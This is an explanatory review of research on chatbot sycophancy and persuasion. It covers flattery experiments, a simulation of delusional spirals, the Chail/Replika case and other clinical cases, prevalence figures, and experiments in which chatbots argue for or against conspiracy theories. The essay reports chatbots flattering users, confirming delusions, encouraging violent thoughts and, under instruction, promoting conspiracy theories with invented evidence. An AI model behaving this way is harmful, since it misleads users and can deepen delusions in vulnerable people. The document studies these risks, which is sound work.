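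The chat also seems to have made people better informed. On questions with a correct answer, participants' errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, both on those questions and on matters of taste or conscience. Since accuracy and confidence rose together on the questions with a correct answer, a rise in confidence after talking to a chatbot doesn't by itself show that flattery misled anyone.

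Participants' guesses about what other people would choose also moved closer together, by 0.11 standard deviations. They may have taken the chatbot's arguments as a sign of how people in general think, in which case consulting it took the place of asking other people. But people often assume that others would choose as they do, so their guesses might have changed only because their own choices had.

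The additional sycophancy cancelled most of the benefit of talking to a chatbot, but it did not leave people further apart than if they had decided alone. When the chatbot had instructions to build participants' confidence, 77% of the arguments favoured their leaning, and the gap between the two sides was only 0.03 standard deviations smaller than without AI, which is indistinguishable from no change.

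### Do users allow for flattery?

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect a chatbot to favour their side and correct for it. Suppose two people are deciding how much of the $3 to send, one leaning generous and the other stingy. The chatbot's information points to $1.20, but it shifts its answer 30 cents toward each person's leaning, telling the generous one $1.50 and the stingy one $0.90. If both expect that slant and correct for it, both arrive at $1.20.

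If the slant is 60 cents and they still expect 30, they hear $1.80 and $0.60 but correct only to $1.50 and $0.90. They remain further apart, as participants did with the more sycophantic chatbot. Someone who expects no slant from an ordinary chatbot also underestimates it. This would explain why participants who used AI at least weekly, and so had more chances to learn how agreeable it is, moved closer together than those who used it less often.

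The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Frequent users might also ask better questions or pay more attention to the answers. Conlon and Schwardmann tested some other explanations. The gap did not shrink more when people chatted for longer, so extra thinking time is probably not the reason. Arguments against a person's leaning also did not appear to sway them more than arguments for it. This supports their account, because a chatbot that offered mostly supporting arguments should have pushed people apart if they weighed both kinds equally and did not correct for flattery. However, the chatbot also gave them facts, and sometimes a number close to the correct answer, which could have brought both sides closer without any such correction.

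The other experiments offer some evidence against the idea that users correct for flattery, since people seem unlikely to correct for a slant they don't notice. Rathje and colleagues found that people saw flattering chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues found that participants often called the supportive model "objective", "fair" or "honest".

These findings could be consistent if people can give someone's approval little weight without thinking he is biased. A diner may ignore a waiter who calls every dish an excellent choice, yet never describe him as dishonest. Researchers could test this by asking users before a conversation how often they expect the chatbot to agree with them, then checking whether its agreement has less effect on those who expect more of it.

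### Do users want more agreement?

Cheng et al. and Rathje et al. both warn that chatbot flattery may spread because people like it. Participants in Cheng et al.'s study rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to the chatbot after a supportive conversation than after a critical one, and they trusted it more. Participants in Rathje et al.'s study preferred flattering chatbots to disagreeable ones and chose to talk to the flattering ones when they could.

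Conlon and Schwardmann compared extra flattery with the ordinary amount. After each chat, participants said whether they wanted the same chatbot for a later decision, knowing that their answer might count. About 65% did, but the more sycophantic version was 1.5 percentage points less popular than the ordinary one. The difference was only marginally significant, so it is weak evidence that people dislike extra flattery, but better evidence that they don't strongly want it.

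These findings are compatible if, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, ordinary chatbots already give users about as much support as they want. A company would then lose users by making its chatbot much harsher and gain few by making it more flattering. But people may want different amounts of support on different subjects. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants were keener to consult the chatbot about questions with a correct answer than about moral ones. Someone who wants to know her tax bill has good reason to prefer accuracy to encouragement, but she may want encouragement after a quarrel with her sister.

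### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the studies compared their chatbots with different things. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, with no group deciding without AI, they would have found that the more sycophantic one left opposite-leaning people 0.18 standard deviations further apart than the other did. A headline saying that sycophantic AI drives people apart would then have been accurate, even though neither chatbot left them further apart than no AI did.

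In Rathje and colleagues' experiments, people who talked to a flattering chatbot ended up about 5 points more extreme than people who talked to a disagreeable one, but nearly half of that difference came from the disagreeable chatbot making people more moderate. Cheng and colleagues made only this kind of comparison, and the split in their results could be similar or quite different. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) uses a more informative design, with a neutral chatbot that presents several perspectives and takes no side. Two of its five studies also include a challenging chatbot.

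The right comparison depends on the question. A company deciding how agreeable to make its product needs to compare different versions, and the studies largely agree that more sycophancy is worse for judgment. Someone wondering whether to consult a chatbot at all needs to know how it compares with what she would otherwise do.

The studies also measured different things. The number-rule experiment measured whether people found the correct rule and how sure they were, while Conlon and Schwardmann's main result is about how far apart people's choices were. Someone can grow more confident while moving towards the other side, as many participants in that second study apparently did. Two people can also move closer together while both move away from the truth, so the improvement in accuracy matters as much as the smaller gap.

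The subject probably matters too, since a chatbot can offer more information about company shares than about a quarrel it has heard only one side of. But a chatbot doesn't always use the information it has. In the number-rule experiment, the unmodified chatbot seldom gave examples that would quickly have exposed most wrong guesses, though it could have.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral decisions and others, but their result may not extend to quarrels, because their moral decisions were about matters like sharing money with a stranger, whom the participant had no reason to resent. Ordinary chatbots may behave differently when the subject is more personal. Lee (2026), in the Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다*, describes an experiment in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot. An unmodified chatbot was about as enjoyable as one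 instructed to validate them, and it prompted about as little reflection.

Even that experiment did not compare the chatbot with thinking a problem over alone or calling a friend. Those comparisons would matter most to someone who has just quarrelled with her sister, because she might have done either instead, and the friend may well have taken her side too. She would probably not have consulted a forum of strangers or a chatbot instructed to criticise her.

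## How can repeated validation carry a person away from what others believe?

The experiments on agreement lasted minutes and dealt with ordinary subjects such as gun control and quarrels. Journalists and clinicians have also described delusional spirals, in which a person becomes steadily surer of a false belief over many exchanges. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

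Chandra and colleagues tested whether repeated validation could lead even someone who reasons perfectly away from what others believe, or whether this happens only to people who are gullible or already ill.

### A perfect reasoner and a flattering chatbot

The model has one user, one chatbot and one question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. Here, the true answer is that they are safe. The user starts out giving each answer a 50% chance of being true and talks to the chatbot for 100 rounds. In each round she voices one of the two answers, with a probability equal to her current belief in it. The chatbot then privately draws two facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.

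The chatbot's next reply depends on its sycophancy rate, π. With probability 1 − π, it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it honestly. With probability π, it gives whichever reply will most strengthen her belief in the answer she has just given, inventing a fact if neither real one will do. It doesn't need to know the truth, and it has no particular conclusion to lead her to. Like the idealised user in Batista and Griffiths's proof, the user follows Bayes' rule but treats every reply as a fair sample.

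Suppose she says she has doubts about the flu shot. The chatbot can mention either that a new study found no link between vaccines and autism or that a child had a severe allergic reaction. A sycophantic chatbot mentions the reaction. She considers such a report 60% likely if vaccines are dangerous and 40% likely if they are not, so her odds that they are dangerous rise from even to 1.5 to 1, or 60%.

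That makes her more likely to voice the doubt again. Three more confirmations raise her confidence in it to 69%, 77% and 84%. In the fifth round she happens to say that her parents always trusted vaccines, hears something reassuring, and drops back to 77%. But at 77% she will voice the doubt about three times in four, so her confidence is more likely to rise than fall. Once she has had 12 more confirmations than contradictions, her odds are 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1, which is over 99%. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic spiral, because someone that sure might act on the belief, for instance by cancelling a vaccination.

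Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each level of sycophancy. With an honest chatbot, a catastrophic spiral almost never happened, because it requires a long run of misleading facts, which has at most a (0.4/0.6)¹², or 0.8%, chance of occurring. With a chatbot that always flattered, half of the simulated users spiralled into the false belief, and nearly all the others became just as sure of the true one. Which belief they reached depended on how they happened to lean early on. The simulation's settings imply that about 3% of users would spiral into the false belief when one reply in ten is sycophantic, 31% when half are, and 44% when eight in ten are. As a rough guide to how often real chatbots are sycophantic, the researchers cite a 2025 estimate of 50% to 70%.

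False information alone doesn't explain these rates. With the same settings, a chatbot that always made up facts at random, regardless of what the user said, would produce a catastrophic spiral about 23% of the time, less than half as often as the flattering chatbot.

### Two remedies, and the assumptions behind the result

Chandra and colleagues first tried forbidding the chatbot to invent anything. It could still choose which true fact to report. At least one of two facts supports the false belief 64% of the time, compared with 40% for a single random fact, so someone who voices that belief will hear true support for it more often than she should. Under the model's settings, a chatbot that always chose its facts this way would cause a catastrophic spiral in about 15% of conversations. That is far better than 50%, but citing accurate sources doesn't solve the problem.

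The second remedy was to warn the user. The warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies, and estimates how often it is being sycophantic as the conversation goes on. Sycophancy still raised her risk significantly when it affected between 10% and 50% of replies. Above that, the flattery became so obvious that she discounted it. The warning doesn't eliminate spirals, as Chandra and colleagues emphasise, but in the model it removes nearly all of the danger. According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, the chart for warned users only goes up to 1.5%.

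Real warnings probably work much less well, because users don't know the chatbot's exact strategy and can't calculate how far to discount its replies. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but kept spiralling. So did Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a great mathematical discovery. A former OpenAI researcher who analysed Brooks's chat logs found agreement in 86% of the exchanges, according to PPC Land.

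The result depends heavily on the user starting at 50%. If she started out 12% confident that vaccines are dangerous, she would reach 99% in fewer than 1% of conversations, however sycophantic the chatbot was, because she would usually voice the true belief and the chatbot would confirm it. Hardly anyone starts out 50% sure that the universe is false, so the model is better at explaining how someone becomes certain about an open question than how a bizarre idea gets started.

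However, people don't bring up ideas in proportion to how much they believe them. A woman who thinks there is a 12% chance that her colleagues are plotting against her may talk about little else. If she raised the plot every time and the chatbot always supported her, 17 replies would make her 99% sure. Fear or fascination could therefore have the same effect as the model's 50% starting point. Both are common in the early stages of psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that typically involves delusions or hallucinations.

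The user in the model also has no other source of information. We can treat π as the share of everything she hears that comes from a flatterer, with the rest coming from honest friends. Her risk is about 3% if her friends account for nine in ten things she hears about vaccines, and 50% if she hears only from the flatterer.

### When the chatbot changes too

In the model, the chatbot responds only to the latest message, whereas in Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues' *Technological folie à deux* (2025), it drifts along with the user. The title refers to a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. A user's suspicions become part of the text the language model uses to calculate its next reply, so the replies grow more suspicious, which strengthens her suspicions. Dohnány and colleagues call this bidirectional belief amplification.

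A chatbot doesn't reject anyone or have needs of its own, so socially anxious people may come to prefer it to other people, and so have fewer chances to learn that others see things differently. People with psychosis are more often isolated to begin with, and they also tend to reach firm conclusions from little evidence.

To test the loop, Dohnány and colleagues simulated 300 conversations in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a worker whose team had gone to lunch without inviting them. A second copy played the chatbot, and a third rated how paranoid each message was. Paranoia in the chatbot's messages predicted paranoia in the user's next message, and vice versa (coefficients of 0.37 and 0.45). This is weak evidence about people, because the "user" was a language model and some of the chatbots had instructions to reinforce paranoia.

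Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, looked for the same loop in real chat logs from 19 people who had developed delusions while using chatbots. A language model classified the roughly 390,000 messages, labelling 15% of the users' and 29% of the chatbots' as endorsing a delusion. Mehta and colleagues then estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of later ones, and how quickly that influence faded.

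Users influenced chatbots strongly but briefly, with only about 22% of the effect left after one more turn. The chatbots' influence on users was weaker at first but faded more slowly, with 42% left. Removing this influence from the statistical model made its predictions significantly worse, which counts against the idea that the chatbots were only echoing their users. On average, though, the chatbots' earlier messages had the largest influence, and it was on their own later ones, roughly tripling the odds that a chatbot message would endorse a delusion. Once a chatbot has called someone a prophet, that reply is part of the text it continues from, so it tends to do so again.

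One message can predict a later one without causing it. If a user stayed up all night talking about a cosmic mission, both sides' messages would be delusional for hours because of the subject and the user's state of mind, and the model's estimate of influence might include some of that effect. The labels were also imperfect. About a third of the user messages that the software marked as delusional did not seem delusional to human raters. But a proper experiment would mean trying to make people delusional, so this kind of evidence may be the best available.

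### Jaswant Singh Chail

Jaswant Singh Chail is Osler's most extreme example of a user whose chatbot seemed to confirm his view of the world. His case is also one of the best documented, because a court heard six days of psychiatric evidence about him. On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found Chail, then 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He said he was there to kill the Queen.

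Hilliard (2023) sets out the order of events in *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard*. Chail told a psychiatrist that he had conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 Amritsar massacre. That spring he applied for military and police jobs, some of them to get closer to the royal family. He bought the crossbow on 9 November and joined the companion app Replika on 2 December, so the chatbot can't have given him the idea.

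Chail's Replika companion, Sarai, may still have encouraged him. When he told it that he was an assassin and asked whether he was mad or delusional, it replied that it didn't think so. On 22 December it reassured him that he could go after his target earlier than planned, and two days later it agreed that they would be united in death. Chail wrote in his journal that he had been lying to almost everyone except Sarai, so no one else had the chance to object. He also asked whether Sarai loved him only because of its programming. It said it was an AI, then said the next day that their love was real. The judge found that Chail sometimes tested reality in this way but didn't accept the results.

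Sarai seems to have helped Chail towards the attack and then helped to stop it. When he said he would probably die, the chatbot replied that it wanted to prevent that and that his purpose was to live. He told the police that he remembered those words while in the castle grounds and gave himself up because of them, and the judge accepted this.

Two of the three psychiatrists thought Chail had been psychotic. The third, Professor Blackwood, thought he was a lonely and angry young man who could still tell fantasy from reality. But Blackwood and one of the other two agreed that the chatbot might have encouraged him. The judge concluded that Chail had become psychotic by Christmas, possibly as early as September, but that he had the idea of killing the Queen before he became ill. He sentenced Chail to nine years, to begin in a secure hospital.

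Nobody can know whether Chail would have gone to Windsor without Sarai. He had heard voices and seen imaginary figures since childhood, and he came to believe that Sarai was one of them, speaking through the app. His accounts also changed over time, and he may have rewritten parts of the journal. The case is good evidence that a chatbot can become part of a delusion and reassure the person who holds it, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot can cause one.

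*You're Not Crazy*, a 2025 case report by Pierre and colleagues, is more relevant to that question because it describes an illness that began during chatbot use. The patient, Ms. A, was a medical professional with no previous psychosis or mania who understood how language models work. After 36 hours without sleep, she began using GPT-4o and tried to find out whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left an AI version of himself for her. She spent another sleepless night pressing the chatbot to "unlock" information about him. Lack of sleep can bring on psychosis by itself, so even this case doesn't isolate the chatbot's effect.

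### How common is it?

The Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel chatbots have harmed them, has collected almost 300 cases of delusional spirals, according to Chandra and colleagues. We can't estimate how common spirals are from that number, because people join the group only after something has gone wrong. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), by Moore, Anthis and colleagues, examined the logs that Mehta and colleagues used. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. But the study left out logs without signs of delusion, so we can't use it to estimate how common spirals are either, or compare these conversations with ordinary ones.

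Medical records let researchers compare the number of cases with the total number of patients. Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center searched the notes of all 215,712 patients who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, and found 28 cases of psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026). PsyPost's *AI and mental health* describes a Danish study of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients over almost three years, in which Olsen and colleagues identified 38 whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed, a wider category than psychosis.

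In October 2025, OpenAI estimated from its own data that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Anthropic's study of how chatbots can disempower their users, examined about 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. About one in 1,300 had severe potential for what the study calls reality distortion, for example because Claude had confirmed a far-fetched theory as fact.

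| Source | What was counted | Out of | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanderbilt | Patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use | 215,712 mental health patients | 0.013% |
| Olsen and colleagues | Patients whom a chatbot may have harmed | Nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users in a given week | 0.07% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential for reality distortion | About 1.5 million Claude conversations | 0.08% |

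The last three percentages are similar only by coincidence, because they count patients over several years, users in one week, and single conversations. The two company figures also don't measure harm. Anthropic assessed how a conversation might affect someone's beliefs, not whether it did. OpenAI's percentage would have meant more than half a million people a week at the time, but people with psychosis use ChatGPT too. The World Health Organization estimates that about one person in 345, or 0.29%, has schizophrenia, so OpenAI could have found 0.07% even if ChatGPT had never made anyone worse.

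The hospital figures, by contrast, are probably too low. The researchers could find a case only if a clinician had asked about chatbots and written down the answer, and some affected people never see a psychiatrist. Still, clinicians would probably have noticed a large epidemic. In *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the Harvard psychiatrist John Torous told the Harvard Gazette that he had expected a wave of patients after reading the news stories, but that it never came.

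### Would these people have become ill anyway?

New technologies have long appeared in delusions. In 1919, a psychoanalyst described patients who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them. Later patients had similar delusions about radio and television, but nobody concludes from this that radio causes schizophrenia. On this view, people who are becoming ill now talk to chatbots because nearly everyone does, and their delusions are about AI because AI is in the news.

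The Vanderbilt study supports part of this objection. Besides the 28 patients with chatbot-linked psychosis, it found another 28 who had delusions about AI but no record of using it, much like the people who once feared the influencing machine. Even among the patients who used chatbots, the chatbot rarely seemed to have set off new symptoms. The researchers judged that it had worsened existing symptoms in 64% of cases and was only the subject of the delusion in another 21%.

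But a chatbot can do harm without starting an illness, and unlike radio, it can answer a person's questions about their delusion. The psychologist Julia Sheffield, one of the Vanderbilt researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in the early stages of psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them. This could explain why 61% of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode, compared with 29% of those who had delusions about AI without using it.

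Age could also explain the overlap between chatbot use and psychosis. Psychosis most often begins in early adulthood, and the University of Michigan's *AI and psychosis* cites survey data in which 22% of Americans aged 18 to 21 used AI for mental health advice. Many young people will therefore be confiding in a chatbot when they first fall ill, whether or not the chatbot contributes to the illness.

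The timing of the Vanderbilt cases is similarly ambiguous. Twenty-four of the 28 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024. But that period makes up 57% of the time the study covered, so it would have included about 16 cases if they had been spread evenly. The other eight could be due to GPT-4o, rapid growth in the number of users, or doctors beginning to ask about chatbots.

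It is also unclear what the chatbot should have said instead. Mehta and colleagues point out that contradicting a delusion often doesn't work. A franker chatbot might therefore not have changed these patients' minds, but it would at least not have given them new reasons to believe their delusions.

Changes to the chatbots may offer a better test. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier benchmark with simulated users, which found GPT-5 much less sycophantic than GPT-4o and less likely to escalate a delusion. If sycophancy drives spirals, cases per user should have fallen after OpenAI switched ChatGPT users to GPT-5 in August 2025, whereas the switch should have made little difference if chatbots merely attract people who are already ill. Any fall might be modest, though. *DelusionEval* (2026) gave current chatbots 589 conversation histories from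 18 people who had spiralled, and the chatbots still produced replies typical of delusional spirals.

Twenty-eight cases at one hospital are too few for this comparison, but many hospitals could pool their records. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford also plan to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment histories, according to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*. They could use the dates in both to check whether a patient's symptoms worsened before or only after the long conversations began.

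## What happens to a belief when a chatbot argues against it?

Chatbots can confirm people's beliefs, but they can also argue against them rather well when instructed to. The first large demonstration involved conspiracy theories, which many psychologists considered nearly immune to evidence. They thought that people believe these theories because the theories meet a psychological need, or that believers treat every official denial as further proof of the plot.

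Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this with 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory. Each person described the theory and the evidence for it, then rated from 0 to 100 how sure they were that it was true. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then argued against the theory and their reasons for believing it. Belief fell by about a fifth on average, and the effect was still there two months later. Participants also became less sure of conspiracy theories they hadn't discussed.

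In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) draw on the published transcripts and report that resistance to the chatbot's arguments was central among the participants most invested in their theory. Some decided the chatbot was naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker."

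### Which part of the conversation does the work

The chatbot in the 2024 experiments had detailed evidence, but it was also patient, polite and apparently neutral, and any of these could explain its success. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature at a time in an experiment with 1,290 Americans. Participants' belief in their chosen theory averaged about 82 out of 100 at the start.

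| What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard conversation) | 10.9 |
| Told the AI to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Told the AI to keep its replies short | 13.8 |
| Presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

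Only the last change, removing evidence, made a detectable difference. Without evidence, the chatbot still said that the theory was false, but it told stories about other mistaken beliefs or asked people to think of, for example, the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, while the standard chatbot made about 13, including that the Apollo flag had a rod along its top edge to hold it out.

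Warmth seems to have mattered much less than evidence. When another AI model rated the conversations, the chatbot without evidence built about as much rapport as the standard one but had only a third of the effect. The chatbot that was supposed only to inform people built far less rapport and worked just as well.

Belief fell almost as much among participants who knew that the AI would try to change their minds as it did among everyone else. If a chatbot will argue against someone whatever she believes, its disagreement by itself is no better as evidence than a flatterer's agreement, but its arguments may still be good. The result therefore suggests that these participants were responding to the arguments more than to the mere fact that the chatbot disagreed.

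The experiment could reliably detect only differences of 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect, so it could have missed a smaller contribution from warmth or apparent neutrality. The instruction to avoid evidence also removed facts, sources and reasoning at once. Someone who says a theory is false but won't say why may seem evasive, which could have weakened the effect further.

In a second experiment, with 903 people and the newer GPT-5.2, some participants received a single message tailored to their belief. Their belief fell by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic. After adjusting for initial belief and the small fall in the unrelated chats, the researchers estimate that one message produced 79% of the full conversation's effect, with a plausible range of 58% to 101%, even though a single message gives people little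 chance to see the chatbot as a companion.

Costello and colleagues also asked participants whether friends and relatives had said they agreed with the theory. If shared reality protects a belief, it should be harder to shift when the people around someone share it. Among the quarter of participants with the most agreement around them, the conversation lowered belief by 7.3 points more than an unrelated chat did, compared with about 13 points across all participants. The estimated trend implies that a person whose whole circle agreed would move 6.5 points less than one whose circle didn't, with a plausible range from 19 points less to 6 points more. The researchers correctly report no reliable difference, but the data don't rule out a large protective effect.

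### Knowing that the source is an AI

In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o argue with 955 people, telling some they were talking to an AI and others they were talking to an "expert". Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points, and belief in other dubious ideas, such as pseudoscience, by about 5. The label made no detectable difference. If people accepted correction from a chatbot because it belongs to no political party and won't think less of them for having been wrong, the same arguments should have worked less well when they seemed to come from a person.

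The researchers never said that the expert was human, though. When participants in that group described the conversation, 45% clearly took their partner for a person and 21% suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the results. In *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025), Boissin says that the identity of the source could still matter in other settings.

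Labelling a chatbot as an AI apparently made it less persuasive in an experiment about COVID-19. In *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) report that belief fell by about 7 points when participants thought they were debating an AI and by about 13 when they thought they were debating a person, although the same model with the same instructions wrote the replies. The researchers had expected the AI label to help. The supposed person was a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, so medical expertise can't explain the difference. Participants considered the "human" more neutral, and this statistically accounted for much of the gap, but they may have judged their partner neutral because it had persuaded them.

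Ballot and colleagues also excluded 87 people who doubted that their partner was human, but had no equivalent reason to exclude anyone who had been told their partner was an AI. If people who are hard to fool are also hard to persuade, these exclusions would make the human label look more effective than it was. The excluded people were similar to the others in initial beliefs, age and education, but they could still have been harder to persuade.

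Both findings may be right. Ballot and colleagues suggest that people are warier of AI on questions about their own health, and that opinions of chatbots had worsened by the time of their experiment. Neither finding supports the idea that people accept a correction because it comes from a machine.

A chatbot can also be less persuasive when people think it is politically biased against them. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, had ChatGPT talk to 2,144 Americans about an economic misconception they held, such as the idea that a government's budget works like a household's. Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and saw a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from that party. Their average correction was 28% smaller,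 at 0.86 points instead of 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4. The warned participants wrote more and argued more, so they hadn't simply stopped listening.

### The same method in reverse

A chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory with facts might also persuade them of one with claims that only look factual. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue either for or against it.

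| Model and instructions | Change in belief when arguing for | Change in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to invent evidence | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
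| Gemini 3 Pro, allowed to invent evidence | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4, allowed to invent evidence | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o changed belief by about the same amount on average whether it argued for or against the theory, unless its instructions required accuracy. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards hardly helped, since the model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations with or without them. In the first two experiments, participants rated the chatbot that promoted the theory as more informative and collaborative than the one that argued against it, and thought its arguments were better, but considered the two about equally unbiased. The difference in ratings is uncertain, because a later analysis of all four experiments, limited to conversations in which the chatbot followed its instructions, favours the chatbot that argued against the theory.

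Arguing for the truth did have one advantage, in that it led more people to abandon a theory. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. Promoting a theory made many people slightly more sympathetic to it.

After the chatbot had promoted a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them and used a second AI conversation to rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. One participant began 49% sure that the government uses chemtrails, supposed chemicals in aircraft trails, to control behaviour. That figure rose to 99% after the first conversation and fell to 10% after the correction.

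People changed their minds again easily, which is encouraging. However, the correction came immediately and included an admission of deception, which people misled in everyday life seldom receive. The researchers couldn't ethically leave participants uncorrected to find out how long the false beliefs would last.

When GPT-4o argued for conspiracy theories, telling it to use only accurate arguments reduced the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds. The instruction didn't detectably weaken its arguments against conspiracy theories. Part of the reduction came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model didn't make the case for the theory, often because it began to set out the facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it was still about 64% as persuasive as the version without the instruction. It could mislead people by choosing suggestive true statements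 and leaving out their context.

GPT-5.2 behaved much like this without any instruction to be accurate. When the researchers told it to promote a theory, it usually argued against the theory instead, and participants' belief fell by 14 points. A company can evidently build a model that resists such instructions, but the other three companies' models followed them in at least 88% of conversations.

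Among those three models, the ones that made fewer false claims raised belief more, with Claude making the fewest and Gemini the most. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison doesn't test whether lying persuades people, but it does suggest that a chatbot can persuade them without relying on lies.

### Private belief and public posts

In the last of these experiments, 1,272 participants also wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. After the chatbot argued against the theory, the share of people willing to post in its favour fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to post against it rose by 22. When the chatbot promoted the theory, it had much less effect. Claude, Gemini and Grok raised the share willing to post in favour by 4 to 9 points, but none of these increases was statistically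 significant.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately believe, because sharing something false can damage their reputation. The difference appeared even among participants whose belief had not moved toward the chatbot's position. Perhaps they had learned what objections critics might raise to their post.

This caution would slow the spread of a false belief, but it could also protect the belief from correction. If someone comes away from a chatbot half convinced of a plot and tells nobody, her friends have no chance to disagree. The posts were hypothetical and public, so we don't know whether people would be as reticent when talking to a friend.

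### Persuasive and accurate are different things

Conspiracy theories are unusual because most are false, so an honest chatbot has plenty of evidence against them. Political questions may have good arguments on both sides. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 models try to persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Providing facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies, moving opinion by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Storytelling and appeals to people's moral values were less effective.

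Information about the user added only about half a point on average, less than one would expect if knowing someone well makes a partner more convincing. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) calls the wider evidence conflicting, because an earlier study found that messages tailored to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive.

Overall, 81% of the models' claims were accurate, but the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to rely on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to make things up. It made more false claims but was no more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making so many claims.

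The number of claims also helps explain why AI can beat skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and paid them to research the issues in advance. The AI models still moved opinion by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. After the researchers coached 43 of the debaters, the gap was 4.1 points. The gap disappeared when the AI had to keep its messages as short as a debater's and write them as slowly, which cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

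Slower and shorter replies also made people feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less, so this comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of information. But people's ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much.

Across the human and AI persuaders in that study, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. The share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with whether participants thought the partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05).

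These findings can be reconciled with *Just the Facts*, where a chatbot that gave shorter replies made a third fewer claims with no detectable loss of influence. In the 2025 political experiments, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. At that rate, omitting 8 or 9 claims, as the shorter replies did, would reduce persuasion by less than 3 points, a difference *Just the Facts* was too small to detect. Another possible explanation is that one good answer to a believer's main reason persuades more than a dozen other facts.

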